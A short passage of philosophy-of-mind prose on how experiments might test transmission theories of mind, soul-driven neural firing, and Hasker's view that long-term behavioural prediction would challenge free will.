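A transmission theory could gain support by predicting something that a production theory does not. If the brain is a receiver, reception might sometimes be faulty, so the same brain state might bring slightly different experiences on different occasions. The silent-room experiment would then test transmission as well as dualism. A defender could avoid the risk of failing that test by saying that reception is perfect, but then the theory would predict nothing new.

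If a nonphysical mind moves the body, some nerve cells should fire without a sufficient physical cause. Gennaro and Fishman say that nobody has detected this, and they count its absence as evidence against the soul. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely scientists were to detect such firing if it happened. If existing recordings had only a one in ten chance of catching it, finding none lowers the odds of a soul that moves the body by a tenth.

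A test of this kind would distinguish between views that evidence from lesions cannot tell apart. Epiphenomenalists and physicalists both expect physical causes to account for everything the brain does, while Hasker expects the mind to affect what the brain does. He says that if someone could predict an ordinary person's behaviour accurately and in great detail over a long period, it would seriously conflict with his belief in free will. He is confident that nobody ever will, but accepts that if someone did, he would have to consider whether his arguments for free will were wrong.
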